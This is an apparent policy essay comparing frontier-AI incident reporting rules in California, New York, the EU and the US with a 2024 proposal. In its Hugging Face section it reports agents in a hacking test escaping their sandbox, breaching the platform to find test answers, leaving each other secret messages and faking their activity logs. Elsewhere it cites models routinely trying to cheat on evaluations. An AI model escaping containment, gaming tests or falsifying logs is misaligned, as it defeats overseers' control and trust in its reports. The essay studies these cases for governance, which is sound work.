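The argument for protecting companies from liability is that they would report more candidly. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Individual doctors' stated intentions are only a rough guide to how companies would behave. A stronger reason is that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, so a reporting duty without any protection could leave them with less to report.

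The argument against legal protection is that it can let companies off too lightly. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A generous safe harbour could give AI developers the same secrecy without going to court, which raises the earlier conflict between learning and accountability again.

Kolt and colleagues propose shielding companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", and suggest environmental and financial regulation as models. This most naturally means that nobody could use the report itself against the company, but an injured person could still sue over the incident using other evidence. Under a broader law, a company could also avoid liability for the incident itself by reporting it.

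On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the filters against biological weapons did not run for almost a year. If someone had been harmed as a result, the narrow rule would have let them sue, while the broad rule might not have. The narrow rule is clearly better, but it has a drawback. The same setting had also switched off logging, so the company's own report might have been the best evidence available, and the injured person might never have learned that it existed.

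Safe harbours also don't fully answer Kolt and colleagues' worry that a duty to disclose test results will discourage testing. Protection makes a bad result less damaging to a company, but a company that runs no tests still has nothing to disclose. The mandatory experiments that Ezell and Bucknall discuss would deal with this directly. A milder option is to protect a company only for risks it has tested for and recorded, which would give it a reason to test.

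Kesari's finding on exemptions for low-risk data breaches gives this idea some support, if he is right that companies investigate more carefully when that can earn them an exemption. An AI developer might still run an easy test just to qualify for the protection, so it would need a standard for what counts as a serious test.

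## How later reporting rules compare

The United States already required some reporting when Kolt and colleagues posted their proposal. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to give the federal government information about the training of powerful models, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that it did not specify what the reports had to contain.

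President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had called for routine reports on models in development, even if nothing had gone wrong. The state laws that followed mostly require reports only after an incident.

### What each set of rules requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

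1. Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

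These thresholds are high. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require a report, whereas Kolt and colleagues want a complete report of any such theft. The Californian report can also be very short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

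New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same four triggers as California's law, but developers must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for this office, and their payments provide the government funding that Kolt and colleagues asked for.

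The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company must report but cannot be fined under the act for failing to.

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. One requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty depends on what a product does, so it is a poor comparison for a proposal about the most capable models.

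The closer match is the duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, allows two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

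The United States still had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI incidents in September 2026, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a data breach law. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under either kind of rule.

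In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its model had filed, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

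The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event falls into a different category.

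| | 2024 proposal | California and New York | EU, general-purpose models | US federal steps, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, judged by capability and risk | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the public may report too | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI developers |
| Trigger | Incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities, and routine development news | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incident | Control incident or near miss |
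| Recipient | Governments, participating developers, independent experts | One state office | European AI Office | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Deadline | None set | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | "Immediately", according to the task force |
| Near misses | Yes | Only some cases of deception | No | Yes, voluntarily |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes, plus regular risk summaries from large developers | Unclear before a model's release | Yes, in training and evaluation |
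| Lessons for other developers | They receive the reports | Anonymised yearly summary for state leaders | No routine sharing | Not settled |
| Legal protection | Safe harbour | Exemption from public-records requests | Confidentiality rules | Not settled |

The laws are stronger than the proposal on deadlines and penalties, and they let the public report incidents. They do much less to get information to other developers. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027 and New York's a year later. A summary that combines a few anonymous incidents may teach engineers very little.

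Neither state offers a safe harbour. Their exemptions keep journalists and competitors from requesting a report, but the RAISE Act expressly preserves existing legal remedies, so a company still has to consider how its report would look in court.

The voluntary federal practices could gain legal force through state law. California and New York may each designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would then break state law if it failed to meet the document's terms. Each state would first have to decide that the federal practices are strict enough, and they may not qualify because they are voluntary.

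### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, turned off the filters that normally block such work, and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

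Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four triggers require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. They thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all of them, and considered the evidence of higher risk the hardest condition to meet.

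Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services reached a firmer conclusion. He told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported.

That answer looks less secure now. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents joined the attack. Faking logs comes close to the statute's wording about subverting a developer's monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. It is still arguable whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, though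 the statute's list includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control.

This trigger is a strange one for a first report, because outside investigators needed weeks to find the facts that decide whether it applies. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies should not have to know what an incident means before they report it. A company that is unsure whether it must report will also tend to decide in its own favour.

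OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach under the EU rules, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the case well. But GovAI notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

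The breach would clearly have been reportable under the 2024 proposal. Kolt and colleagues list cybersecurity incidents among the events developers should report, with no minimum number of victims, and ask for an account of safeguards that failed. Governments would have received the full record, including details of the unreleased model. Other participating developers would have learned how the models got out, which would have mattered because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

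The proposal has gaps here too. It sets no deadline, and in its voluntary form it would have bound OpenAI only if the company had joined. It also doesn't require an independent investigation, since its auditors' role is to catch false reports. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

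OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Newsom had told state agencies to draw up safety regulations. The recommendations that followed in November are not law. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

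### Models used inside the company

The unreleased model in the breach was more capable than any model OpenAI had released, and it ran with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect this to be common, because developers are usually the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. A reporting rule that starts at release would not cover the period before it, when officials know least about a model.

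California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which California accepts these summaries. This requirement is the closest either law comes to the routine development reports in the 2024 proposal, but it is much less extensive. Kolt and colleagues want a model card for each unfinished model, while the states require a summary of whatever assessment the company chose to make.

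Arnold and Llerena warn that without a minimum standard for such assessments, companies have a reason to skimp on them or skip them. SB 53 reduces this risk somewhat by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess internal use, although developers still write the framework themselves. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law doesn't.

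The two states also differ on who else may see the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California's law lets officials forward incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. If a California summary described a model with alarming new hacking skills, the federal agencies best able to assess the danger might never receive it. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would avoid this problem by sending reports directly to bodies with the relevant expertise.

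### GovAI's recommendations and the dispute over near misses

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for the American state laws and the EU rules. Several resemble the 2024 proposal, but the proposal has little or nothing on investigation and follow-up.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest equivalent in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Includes near misses, but can be voluntary |
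| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Covered, though not singled out |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | None |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an action to an AI agent | None |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Lists documents, with no rule on keeping logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Safe harbour in the legal version |
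| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen, and share the lessons | Shares the lessons, with no check on repairs |

The Hugging Face breach supports the less familiar items. The public waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked the platform, and the agents had falsified some of the records that investigators needed. Better tracing and protected logs would help with both problems, whatever threshold a law uses.

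The recommendation on near misses is the most contested because the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary information sharing and fears that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot.

In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm. A rule that required reports only after harm would therefore have collected only 180 of every 1,000 reports, and one that required them only after major harm, as most of SB 53's triggers do, fewer than 10. But officials who collected every report would have had to read more than a hundred for each one about major harm.

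The proportions could be even more lopsided in AI. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a developer running hundreds of thousands of tests might have thousands to report. The Forum would then be right that nobody could find the important ones.

But the Forum's alternative has a serious weakness because its own exchange doesn't yet include governments. OpenAI's irregular activity in May also shows what voluntary reporting can miss. Nobody was required to report it, but if it was an early sign of the later breach, a report could have warned officials and other developers weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

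A narrower definition would meet much of the Forum's objection. The federal agencies' version covers only events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which should exclude failed attempts that had no chance of success. Periodic reports could also help. Arnold and Llerena suggest them for events that need no rapid response, and large developers in California and New York already make a regular filing to which they could add near misses. Officials would then get one document a quarter from each company, separate from any urgent reports. Mandatory reporting of near misses seems better than voluntary reporting, provided the law also protects companies from punishment for what they report.

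### Resemblance and influence

The documents don't support crediting Kolt and colleagues with shaping the laws, despite the many features the laws share with their proposal. SB 53's findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also says that the bill's new provisions draw on that group's recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

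Two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Gillian Hadfield, reviewed a draft of the working group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Hadfield also advised on California's November 2026 recommendations. Anderljung and Lennart Heim worked at GovAI when they co-wrote the 2024 paper. These authors may well have carried the paper's ideas into these discussions, but reviewing a draft doesn't show that any particular provision came from the paper.

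Government rules and proposals also influenced the paper. Kolt and colleagues wrote that their categories broadly align with the disclosure rules in the 2023 executive order, the EU AI Act and a British proposal. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws matches the one in the executive order, and the paper recommends no computing threshold. The paper's most distinctive idea, reciprocity between developers, appears in none of the laws.
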